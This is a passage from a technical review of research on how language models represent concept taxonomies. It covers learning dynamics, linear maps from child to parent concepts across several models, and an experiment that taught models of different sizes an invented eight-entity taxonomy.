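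Karkada and colleagues found that this kind of geometry does not require the words to appear together. In word embeddings, the months of the year form a circle because how often two months co-occur depends on the time between them. The circle remained at moderate widths even after they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the season and so carry the same pattern. If taxonomies work in the same way, words such as "feather" and "swim" help to separate birds from fish, and a calculation that uses only the words in the tree understates how robust the split is.

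### Broad distinctions first in time

A similar order appears during training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and has to predict its properties, such as "can fly". Their network is a deep linear one, which multiplies the input $x$ by two weight matrices in turn:

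$$\hat{y} = W^2W^1x$$

A single matrix could compute exactly the same predictions. But two matrices learn differently, and the mathematics remains simple enough to solve.

The data enter through a matrix of correlations between items and properties. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate patterns:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha\top}$$

Each $v^\alpha$ places the items along one distinction, such as animals against plants, and $u^\alpha$ lists the properties that go with it, such as moving or having roots. The singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the distinction. Saxe and colleagues generated hierarchical data by passing properties down a tree with a small chance of changing at each branch, as in evolution. In these data, broader distinctions have larger singular values.

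If all the weights start out tiny, the network's grasp of a distinction, $a(t)$, rises from its starting value $a_0$ to $s$ along an S-shaped curve:

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

If $a_0$ is a small number $\varepsilon$, learning the distinction takes a time of about

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. Strong distinctions take less time because of the $s$ in the denominator. That $s$ comes from having two matrices. The size of each matrix's update depends on the weights in the other, so a distinction grows slowly while both are small and then speeds up, sooner if it is strong. A network with only one matrix lacks this feedback, and its learning time is $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$.

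The eigenvalues of the organism tree can illustrate the difference. Suppose a network faced distinctions with those strengths and started from $\varepsilon = 0.001$. In units of $\tau$, the learning times would be:

| Distinction | Strength | Two matrices | One matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants against animals | 2.71 | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 | 4.2 | 7.5 |

A network with two matrices learns to separate plants from animals before it learns to separate flowers from trees, while a network with one matrix learns both distinctions at about the same time.

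Partway through training, the network also typically starts to predict, wrongly, that salmon can fly, because it has learned that canaries and salmon are both animals but not yet how they differ. The error shrinks once the network learns to separate birds from fish. The network gets briefly worse on this one fact as a side effect of reducing its overall error as fast as possible.

A network does not always learn the broadest split first. Saxe and colleagues construct data in which it learns an intermediate level first because the categories at that level are unusually different from one another. For instance, if birds and fish had less in common than animals and plants do, the network could learn the bird–fish split first. They suggest this may be why people often learn names such as "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin".

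### From properties to next-token prediction

Language models receive no list of properties, so *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) treats the words that can follow a context as if they were its properties. Its matrix has a row for every word and a column for every context. Each entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise, with the column's average then subtracted. A flexible enough model, trained for long enough, arranges its word and context vectors along the singular vectors of a matrix close to this one. Under a squared-error loss, it learns the $k$-th concept at a time proportional to $1/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the concept's singular value.

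In one experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". It separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data. Finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between the 40th and 200th passes.

Three of the theory's assumptions don't hold for real language models. It uses squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy. It assumes every context can have its best vector, even if a transformer couldn't compute it. It also requires the width to be at least as large as the vocabulary, so we can't use it to predict what a narrow model leaves out.

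Zhao and Thrampoulidis also examined ordinary text, using 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from children's stories and from Wikipedia. Single directions rarely matched a category a person could name. Combinations of five to seven directions did, but most of these categories were grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions. In small samples of text, grammar appears to produce stronger patterns than taxonomy does.

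### What training runs show

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed the unembeddings of Pythia models through training. It fitted linear probes for 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, and controlled for word frequency and length. The categories became decodable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or after roughly 1 to 3 billion of the 300 billion tokens. The unembeddings also reorganized fastest around this time in all three model sizes tested (160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). These results fit the prediction that broad categories come early, and give no sign that larger models learn them at a very different time. The probes covered only broad categories, so the results don't show whether finer ones come later.

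An experiment with an artificial language gives better evidence for the full order. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained a transformer on strings whose words belonged to categories, subcategories and sub-subcategories, defined only by which words could follow which. The broadest categories had formed clusters in the model's word vectors by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

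*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) found that GPT-2 distinguishes classes of English verbs before it distinguishes the verbs within a class. For verbs of giving and verbs of motion, the class distinction came about 50 training steps earlier. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) replies that a learner that stores only individual examples, and doesn't represent classes, can produce the same order. Another limitation is that Jian and Manning measured the model's predictions, which depend on the unembeddings as well as on the layers below. He et al. showed that a model's final vectors can contain information that its unembeddings don't yet express, and that raising the learning rate of the unembeddings alone closes this gap sooner. The order in which distinctions appear in a model's output is therefore only indirect evidence of the order in which the model learns them.

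### Predictions for training time and data

If these theories describe language models, longer training should add finer branches to the hierarchy. A model stopped early would have the main branches but fail to distinguish many of the concepts within them. Later training would separate those concepts without rearranging the main branches. A later section describes an experiment that tested Saxe and colleagues' theory by teaching language models an invented taxonomy.

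More text should have a similar effect, even for a model that has stopped improving on its current text, because the co-occurrence counts of rare words are noisy. In the organism tree, a gap of 0.91 separates the plant–animal split from the next pattern, but a gap of only 0.07 separates the two finer splits from a pattern that compares levels. Noise that barely changed the plant–animal split could therefore distort the finer ones.

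Saxe and colleagues also found that noise can hide a small category completely. They considered a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties in total. The network learns it only if

$$\mathrm{SNR}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}} > 1$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties passes with a score of 1.26. One of 20 items and 20 properties scores 0.32, and the network does not learn it at all. Small categories might therefore appear fairly suddenly as better data lift them over the threshold.

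Longer training and cleaner statistics would both favour the larger Gemma 3 models, which trained on more text than the smaller ones.

### Predictions for width

The co-occurrence theory implies that narrow and wide models should share the same top branches, and that wider models should have more of the lower ones. The hierarchy should deepen slowly as width increases. A binary tree has one split at the top, two at the next level and four below that, so each further level needs about as many new directions as all the levels above it combined. Ignoring patterns that are not splits, doubling the width makes room for about one more level. The largest Ministral model is less than twice as wide as the smallest, so by this count their hierarchies would differ by less than one level.

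Superposition could weaken the prediction considerably. In the first section's toy example, a model cut to width two kept all four words distinct by using one vector entry for both the flower–tree and bird–fish splits. The co-occurrence theory instead gives flower and tree the same vector, because it assumes that the model is trained to reproduce every entry of $M$ with dot products, and sharing doesn't help with that. A transformer has nonlinear layers and can use the fact that nothing is both a plant and an animal, so it may keep fine distinctions that the theory predicts it will lose.

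*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry (2026)* suggests that the two accounts partly overlap. In a network trained on Wikipedia text, the vectors for the months formed the same circle as the leading principal components of the data, and words such as "Christmas" lined up with the months they accompany. Related concepts shared directions, and their overlap reflected real correlations, not just interference. A narrow model might likewise store "flower" and "tree" mainly by what they have in common and only weakly by how they differ.

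Nava and Wyart did not compare models of different sizes. Their closest test of width was to keep fewer eigenvectors of the Wikipedia matrix and check that the association between words still declines with WordNet distance. Their two language models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both have a width of 2,048. The theory gives no role to parameters apart from width, since $M$ depends only on the text. Two models of equal width, fully trained on the same text, should have the same hierarchy in their word vectors even if one has many more layers. If deeper models have better hierarchies at the same width, the cause must be something that pairwise word statistics leave out, such as using context to distinguish a word's senses.

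## Linear maps from child to parent concepts in four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters

Unembedding vectors are fixed and belong to single tokens, so they can't show how a model gets from "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player" as it processes a sentence. Sakata and colleagues looked for concept hierarchies in the intermediate layers by approximating the step from child to parent with a linear map. They could read the parent from the child's vector fairly well in all four models. Editing that vector to change a model's answer worked least often in the largest model.

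### From a relation to a matrix

The idea of representing a relation by a matrix goes back to work by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton around 2000. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, applied it to modern language models. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", a model builds a vector $s$ for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and later a vector $o$ from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation in between, $o = F(s)$, is nonlinear, but for small changes around an example $s_i$ it is approximately linear:

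$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the output changes when each entry of the input changes slightly. Averaging over $n$ examples of the relation gives a single matrix and a constant:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

If the relation is linear, $Ws + b$ should also give the right answer for new subjects. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues had to multiply $W$ by a constant greater than 1, because the average Jacobian underestimates how steeply the output changes.

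The tests covered 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, a linear map reproduced the model's prediction for most subjects. The map matched 85% of the model's predictions for a relation linking objects to a broader class, but only 6% for the relation between companies and their chief executives. A model can therefore answer questions about a relation even when no such map describes how it does so.

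Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran the map backwards. They started from the vector $o_c$ for an answer such as "France" and computed which direction in the subject's space leads to it:

$$v_c \propto W^{\dagger}(o_c - b)$$

Averaging the result over examples and scaling it to length 1 gives a direction. The pseudo-inverse $W^\dagger$ keeps only the strongest patterns in $W$, since inverting the weak ones would mostly amplify noise. In Llama 2 7B, classifying with these directions gave the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier.

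Sakata and colleagues estimate a separate map for each level of each hierarchy, using eight training examples per map. The step from Osaka to Japan therefore has a different matrix from the step from Japan to Eastern Asia.

### Reading a parent and changing it

The hierarchies cover locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. Sakata and colleagues kept only the links that a model got right in a multiple-choice test, then split each hierarchy by its main branches. For locations, they trained the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so a map that had only memorized European countries would fail.

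For Accuracy, the predicted parent is the concept whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's vector. With Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted parent of dolphin was correctly cetacean, but at the next level up the prediction was fish instead of mammal.

For Causality, the researchers edit the vector $h$ at the child's last token, in every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{new} - v_{old})$$

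In the same model, an edit turned Hank Aaron from a baseball player into a soccer player, but another failed to turn LeBron James into a tennis player.

The invented four-word model from the first section shows how the two scores can differ. If $W$ keeps entry 1 and erases the others, and $b$ is zero, then flower, (2, 1, 0), and tree, (2, −1, 0), both map to plant, (2, 0, 0). The direction for plant is (1, 0, 0) and the one for animal is (−1, 0, 0). Flower therefore has a dot product of 2 with plant and −2 with animal, and reading works perfectly.

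Editing flower towards animal subtracts $4.47\beta$ from entry 1. With $\beta = 0.4$, entry 1 is then 0.21, still on the plant side, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it is −0.24, on the animal side. A perfectly linear concept can therefore get a Causality of zero if the edit is too weak.

### The space the maps use

Both scores peaked when the pseudo-inverse kept about 150 to 250 dimensions. The best setting rose from 128 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 256 in the 14-billion Qwen, but stayed at about 4 to 5% of the model's width. This doubling doesn't mean that the larger model has twice as much hierarchy, because the best setting also depends on how many dimensions the pseudo-inverse can keep before noise outweighs the signal. The tree of persons has fewer than 35 parents at its widest level, and 34 dimensions are enough to separate them.

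Each domain largely has its own subspace. When Sakata and colleagues applied a map trained on one domain to another, Accuracy often stayed fairly high but Causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. Several domains evidently share some of the information that identifies a parent, but the directions that change the model's answer are mostly specific to each domain, which would not have shown up in a test that only reads concepts.

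The arrangement of concepts within these subspaces looked similar across domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for locations clustered by continent and separated by depth within each continent. To compare whole arrangements, the researchers used persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records when the points merge into clusters and when loops form and close. The distance between these records averaged 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text. The second figure is hard to interpret because the nouns' vectors came straight from a layer, whereas the concept directions had passed through the inverse map and been scaled to length 1.

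### The size comparison

To compare the models fairly, Sakata and colleagues scored them on the links that all four had answered correctly. The last two columns below are averages of the published scores for the five domains:

| Model | Accuracy, organisms | Causality, organisms | Accuracy, all domains | Causality, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
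| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Accuracy shows no clear trend with size. Causality falls from each row to the next, most steeply for organisms. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations that influence Qwen3 14B's predictions "may not be linearly encoded".

The shared test set excludes every item the smallest model got wrong, so it can't show whether larger models know more of the tree. This matters little for organisms, since the smallest model passed the multiple-choice test on 354 of the lowest-level items and the largest on 385. It matters more for research topics, where the numbers were 1,302 and 1,913.

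### Is the largest model really less linear?

The strongest reason for doubt is in the paper's own appendix. In the main experiment, the prompt was a multiple-choice question that listed the possible parents. Sakata and colleagues also tried plain sentences of the form "X is a". On each model's own test set, Causality for organisms was:

| Model | Multiple choice | Plain sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.72 |
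| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Rewording the question raised Qwen3 14B's score for persons from 0.28 to 0.78. It shouldn't help this much if the relevant representations were simply nonlinear. When the question lists the options, the model may compare them with the child concept in a way that the edit doesn't affect.

The rewording also removes the decline within the Llama family, where the 8-billion-parameter model now scores at least as high as the 3-billion one in every domain. Qwen3 14B still scores below Qwen3 8B in four of the five domains.

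The appendix also reports edits with a cruder direction, the average of the vectors of a parent's children. With plain sentences, these averages changed Qwen3 14B's answers more often than the Jacobian-based directions did for locations (0.79 against 0.71) and organisms (0.54 against 0.47). The gap for locations is larger than the variation between training samples, but the gap for organisms is not. Adding an average is also a linear edit, so the model must contain some usable linear structure that the Jacobian method misses.

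Tuning might also explain part of the decline. Sakata and colleagues took the child's vector from layer 12 in both Llama models, which have 28 and 32 layers, but from layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3 8B and layer 25 of 40 in Qwen3 14B. Chanin and colleagues found that directions from earlier layers are better for editing and worse for reading. Sakata and colleagues chose the settings with the best average of the two scores, which could favour reading at the expense of editing. The strength $\beta$ may also matter. Chanin and colleagues tuned it separately for each model, to 0.05 for GPT-J and 0.075 for Llama 2 7B, whereas Sakata and colleagues list the layers and rank for each model but no $\beta$.

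Model family also complicates the comparison by size, because the two models with the lowest Causality are both Qwen models. The smallest Llama isn't an independent example of a small model either. Meta distilled it from larger models, so some of its hierarchy may come from a model more than 20 times its size.

Distillation probably doesn't explain the drop between the two Qwen models, because Sakata and colleagues used the base versions, which learned from the same text. This drop is the study's best evidence for an effect of size, but it comes from one pair of models and could still reflect tuning.

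*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to equate a low score with nonlinearity. Its linear probe, trained to reproduce a model's answer probabilities from a sentence's vector alone, found linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed. For the tense of a sentence, the probe's probabilities differed from the model's by only 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0 means identical. The larger model was more linear on this test, but the two models come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference. The probe also only reads the vectors and doesn't test whether changing them would change the model's answers.

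Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that a linear map's success depends less on the relation than on what the subject's vector already contains. They used the prompt "X is known for", which doesn't specify a relation, to measure which words the vector made likely. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, this measure predicted how well a Jacobian-based map would work, with a rank correlation of 0.74. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. If they are right, a model could score low because it doesn't put "mammal" prominently into its vector for "dolphin" but retrieves it later.

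Their analysis also suggests that different relations may not need entirely separate maps. They combined the constant from the map for capitals with the matrix (the part that depends on the country) from the map for largest cities, and tested the result on 22 countries. The combined map produced the correct capital for 12 of them, as many as the original map for capitals. Most of the difference between the two relations was in the constant, and the matrices were nearly interchangeable. The same may be true of the maps for different levels of a taxonomy.

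### Other tests of linearity by size

Earlier work suggested that concepts become more linear as models grow. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that linear probes for the locations of places and dates of events improved with model size, and Marks and Tegmark reported the same for the truth of statements. For place and time, a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) did hardly better than a linear one. Like Accuracy, these results concern how well information can be read from a model's activations.

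Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, extended this kind of test to 25 models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used Marks and Tegmark's probe, here the difference between the average vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They fitted it to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences from another benchmark. It beat a probe with shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points on 13% of the sets in the smallest Pythia model and 94% in Qwen3 14B.

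Qwen3 14B, which had the lowest Causality in Sakata and colleagues' study, had the highest success rate of all 25 models in Li and Kim's. Li and Kim studied grammaticality, which isn't a taxonomy, and made no edits, but their result makes it less plausible that Qwen3 14B is unusually unlikely to encode information linearly.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the two terms of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred together in the training text of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. A relation's average count correlated with its Causality at 0.82. Once the count passed a threshold, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, whether the model reached it early or late in training. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in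 OLMo 1B.

Merullo and colleagues caution that three models can't show that size has an effect, and the relations they studied were facts rather than categories. But if the pattern holds, a larger model needs fewer training examples to form an editable linear relation, whereas the four-model comparison suggests the opposite. More training text should also help, because rarer relations would then appear often enough. For example, stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but edits worked for only 44%.

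## An invented taxonomy taught to models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters

Sakata and colleagues' four models differed in training data, design and tuning as well as in size. *Latent Taxonomies*, by Jan Sobotka and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of size. The researchers taught a small invented taxonomy to models of different sizes, using the same text, and tested whether the models used the taxonomy to guess facts they had never read. The models did use it this way, but the larger models used it less.

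The test is based on what psychologists call category-based property induction, the human habit of extending a property from one category to similar ones. People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, found that language models extend new properties in a similar way, most readily between categories that are both taxonomically related and very similar. With real categories, however, it is hard to tell whether a model inferred a property or learned it from its training text. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing every entity and property.

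### Eight entities and what they share

The taxonomy is a binary tree with eight entities at the bottom, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper". Each of the seven nodes above them carries two properties, and every entity below a node has that node's properties. A property is a made-up verb and adverb, as in "bisder gruffles deakly". Two entities directly under the same node form a pair and share all six of their properties. Entities from different pairs in the same half of the tree share four, and entities from opposite halves share two. No sentence names a category, so a model can discover the tree only from which entities share which properties.

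One more property, the probe, tests induction. For example, the models are trained on the statement that bisder "chubbles bragely" but never on the same statement about ruper, the other member of its pair. Each of the six remaining entities has its own control property, such as "chubbles rourly".

The researchers continued the original training of partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models for 10,000 steps. In each of the first 5,000 steps, 28 of the 32 text sequences came from the model's usual data and 4 contained the invented facts, with one sequence for each level of the tree and one for the probe and control properties. The invented facts made up about 2 to 4% of the tokens. They appeared in 30 sentence patterns, so a model could not succeed by learning a single phrasing.

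### The induction advantage

To test a model, Sobotka and colleagues give it a sentence that begins "ruper chubbles" and record how probable it finds each adverb. None of the seven candidates ever followed "ruper" in the invented text. A model that extends properties along the tree should prefer "bragely", the adverb it learned for ruper's sibling, to the six control adverbs. The induction advantage measures this preference:

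$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\left(\log p(P \mid f(E)) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{C_i \in C}\log p(C_i \mid f(E))\right)$$

Here $E$ is the tested entity, $P$ is the probe property, $C$ is the set of six controls, and $F$ is a set of 12 sentence patterns, 10 of which the models did not see in training.

The following log-probabilities, for a single sentence pattern, are invented to illustrate the calculation:

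| Adverb learned for | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ruper's sibling (the probe) | −3 | −5 |
| each of the 2 other entities in ruper's half | −5 | −5 |
| each of the 4 entities in the other half | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Average of the 6 controls | −6 | −6 |
| **Induction advantage** | **3** | **1** |

Model A makes the probe about 20 times as likely as a typical control, since $e^3 \approx 20$. Model B has learned the two halves of the tree but not the pairs within them, and it still scores above zero. A low score can therefore come from a model that has learned the broad division but not the finest one, or from one that has learned both weakly.

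### A tree in the vectors

In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the taught facts became the most probable, followed by the probe for the untaught sibling and then the controls. The gap between the probe and the controls disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties, which is good evidence that the models were using the taxonomy rather than an accidental resemblance between the made-up words.

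The tree was also present in the models' internal vectors. Sobotka and colleagues took each entity's vector from a middle layer and clustered them into pairs, then into groups of four. The result matched the invented tree exactly in OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly in Pythia 160M. The same method did not recover the tree before the models were taught the facts.

The method always produces a balanced binary tree, so the only evidence in a tree is which entities it groups together. Eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck, although the published trees come from a single run. The similarity between two entities' vectors, averaged over three runs, also rose with the number of levels the entities shared, as Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts.

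With a few exceptions, models showed a larger induction advantage when they had more ordinary training before being taught the taxonomy, even though the earlier text was unrelated to the invented entities. The researchers tested this by starting Pythia 160M from checkpoints between 0 and 143,000 steps, and OLMo 2 1B from checkpoints between 0 and 1.9 million steps.

### Weaker induction in larger models

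The induction advantage shrank with model size, whereas it grew with longer training. It fell from Pythia 70M to Pythia 2.8B and from OLMo 2 1B to OLMo 2 7B, with the same invented facts in every case. The decline was clearest between the smallest and largest models. This is surprising because longer training and larger size both make a model better at predicting ordinary text. If general knowledge of language were what helped induction, larger models should have done better too.

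Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize individual facts so fast that they have little need to find what the facts have in common. A smaller model can't learn every pairing of entity and property separately in the time available, so it reduces its errors sooner by representing the shared categories. If so, larger models should memorize faster and generalize more slowly. In the Pythia family, larger models did learn the taught facts sooner, and their induction advantage was already lower during the first 1,000 steps. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, that larger language models memorize ordinary training text faster.

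The two trends occur together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. A more direct test would compare models once they have memorized the facts equally well, instead of after the same number of steps.

The explanation has to be about speed, because storage is not scarce. The taxonomy has only 55 facts: 48 pairings of an entity with a shared property, one probe and six controls. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Even at a generous 20 bits per fact, the whole taxonomy would fit in about 300 parameters. Most of a trained model's capacity is probably already in use, but a 70-million-parameter model could surely make room for 55 facts, especially after seeing each one thousands of times.

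The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is a more serious problem. Sobotka and colleagues used a single rate when they compared checkpoints, so that it could not distort the result, but when they compared sizes, each model kept the rate of its original training run. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists a rate of 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.00016 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, a sixfold difference. Larger models memorized faster despite their lower rates, so that finding looks solid, but the weaker induction could be partly an effect of the learning rate.

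### What the size result leaves open

The decline is in the models' predictions, not in the arrangement of their vectors. Sobotka and colleagues report clustering results for only two models, neither among the largest, so Pythia 2.8B might contain a perfect copy of the tree and make little use of it.

This can happen with other kinds of knowledge. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but could rarely combine two of them, for example to name a drug that targets a protein found in a given tissue. The researchers then copied the vector for the entity in the question from one layer of a model into another, choosing the layers that worked best. On questions that combined biomedical facts, this raised the success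 rate from 8–18% to 32–54%. The models had stored the information in layers where the rest of the computation could not use it.

Size also had a different effect in that study. Success at combining biomedical facts, without any copying, rose from 8% in the smallest Qwen model to 12% in the largest, and from 10% to 18% in the Llama models. With academic facts there was no consistent trend. Combining two facts differs from extending a property to a sibling, but if faster memorization generally made knowledge less usable, one would expect larger models to do worse at this too.

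There are other reasons for caution about the size trend:

- The OLMo 2 comparison has only two sizes, so it can confirm the direction of the Pythia trend but not its shape.
- Each result is an average of three runs. Each run used new made-up words, which guards against an unlucky vocabulary, but three is few for a small difference between neighbouring sizes.
- The batches were much smaller than in the original training. When the researchers repeated the experiment with full-sized batches, induction still appeared but developed more slowly. They did this only for Pythia 160M, so it is unclear whether the size trend would survive.
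- A balanced tree of eight entities without exceptions is far simpler than any natural taxonomy.

Once the invented facts stopped appearing in training, both the facts and the induction faded within a few hundred steps. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes a similar pattern for single facts, which a model learns a little at each encounter and partly forgets before the next. Natural taxonomies fade less because birds and animals appear throughout the training text.

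A larger invented taxonomy proved harder to generalize from. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built one with 110 categories, copied from real animals and objects but with nonsense words in place of the real ones. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on articles about it. The model could draw some conclusions that the articles only implied, but it did much worse on categories for which the articles stated only the parent. Putting the articles in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on most questions, but hardly any better on these. They tested only one size of model for this, so we can't tell from the study whether a larger model would have done better.

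Models may need to be a certain size to use a taxonomy to reason about new information in a prompt. Sobotka and colleagues taught models only the shared properties, then stated the probe and controls in the prompt. Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B extended the probe to the correct sibling. Pythia 160M was unsuitable for this test because it could not copy a property from the prompt when the same entity came up again.

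### Memorization and generalization in other experiments

Work on very small models gives some support to the idea that extra capacity encourages memorization. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial language with six word categories that had to appear in a certain order. The models were trained on half of the 100,000 possible combinations of the five main categories. At first, models of all sizes treated new combinations much like familiar ones, which means they had learned the categories. Over a million training steps, the smallest model, with a width of 8, kept doing this. The largest, with a width of 64, came to favour the combinations it had seen and gave the others less and less probability.

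In a second experiment, the models received the average vector of a category's words as input. Early in training, they predicted the right kind of next word from this average, as they would from a member of the category. The largest model, with a width of 128, eventually failed to do this, although it still predicted well from the actual words. Several interpretability methods in earlier sections represent a category by an average of its members. Such an average could be a poor guide to a model that has memorized heavily, even if the model handles each member correctly.

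However, the order of events differs from that in the invented taxonomy. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott's larger models generalized first and lost the ability after about 128 passes through the same text, whereas the larger Pythia models were already behind in the first 1,000 steps. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also found that larger models started better, with lower error on unseen text early in fine-tuning, but then deteriorated faster.

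Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report a trade-off between generalizing and memorizing, though in a very narrow test. They trained models on single-digit sums but held back four, such as 5 + 7. A model with about 1,500 parameters solved all four, while models with between 5,000 and 10.6 million parameters solved none. But the smallest model could memorize only 8% of a list of capital cities, which the others learned completely. It also failed every addition involving numbers above 9, so it had not learned arithmetic in general.

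The best evidence on the other side comes from Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two new tasks. In one task, the model had to compare two of 100 arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. The larger models learned the task even when examples were much rarer. They also correctly compared pairs they had not seen, so they had learned the order and not just the examples.

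The proposed explanation is that small models forget rare tasks between examples. Each example changes the weights a little, but in a small model the updates from ordinary text overwrite that change before the next example arrives. A larger model keeps more of the change and can build on it. On this account, memorization helps generalization, because a model can't learn what several examples have in common if it has lost the earlier ones.

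The two findings may be compatible. Sobotka and colleagues put the invented facts in every batch, so even the smallest model had almost no time to forget them. This schedule removed the advantage that Huang and colleagues identify in larger models but left any disadvantage of fast memorization in place. Most facts about real taxonomies appear much less often in a training corpus, so larger models could well learn them better.

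*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also found that larger models generalized better. It compared Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same mathematical solutions. The larger models were more likely to learn reasoning that transferred to other problems, while the smaller ones tended to imitate the surface form of the solutions.

### Would more data reverse the trend?

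Sobotka and colleagues point out that developers normally increase data and model size together, and that larger models may need more exposure before they group the entities. The closest existing test is *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of many sizes on networks of facts, then tested them on missing facts that could be inferred by a rule. For example, "A is C's grandfather" follows from "A is B's father" and "B is C's father". After long training, error on the missing facts fell with model size up to a point and then rose. The best model size increased with the number of facts, entities and relations.

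If the same holds for taxonomies, 55 facts may be so few that every Pythia model is larger than the best size, and a richer taxonomy would move the peak towards the larger models. In Wang, Tan and colleagues' experiments, larger models could match the best result if training stopped early enough, so they did worse because they overfitted, not because they were unable to infer the missing facts.

"More data" could mean repeating the same 55 facts or adding new entities to each category. Repetition would mostly give a model more chances to memorize the facts. With new entities, storing every fact separately would take more capacity, and the model would have better evidence of what the members of a category share. *Facts in Stats* (2025) suggests that variety matters more than capacity. Transformers with 1, 4 and 10 layers all failed to recall facts in new contexts when the training text had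 shown those facts in too few different contexts.

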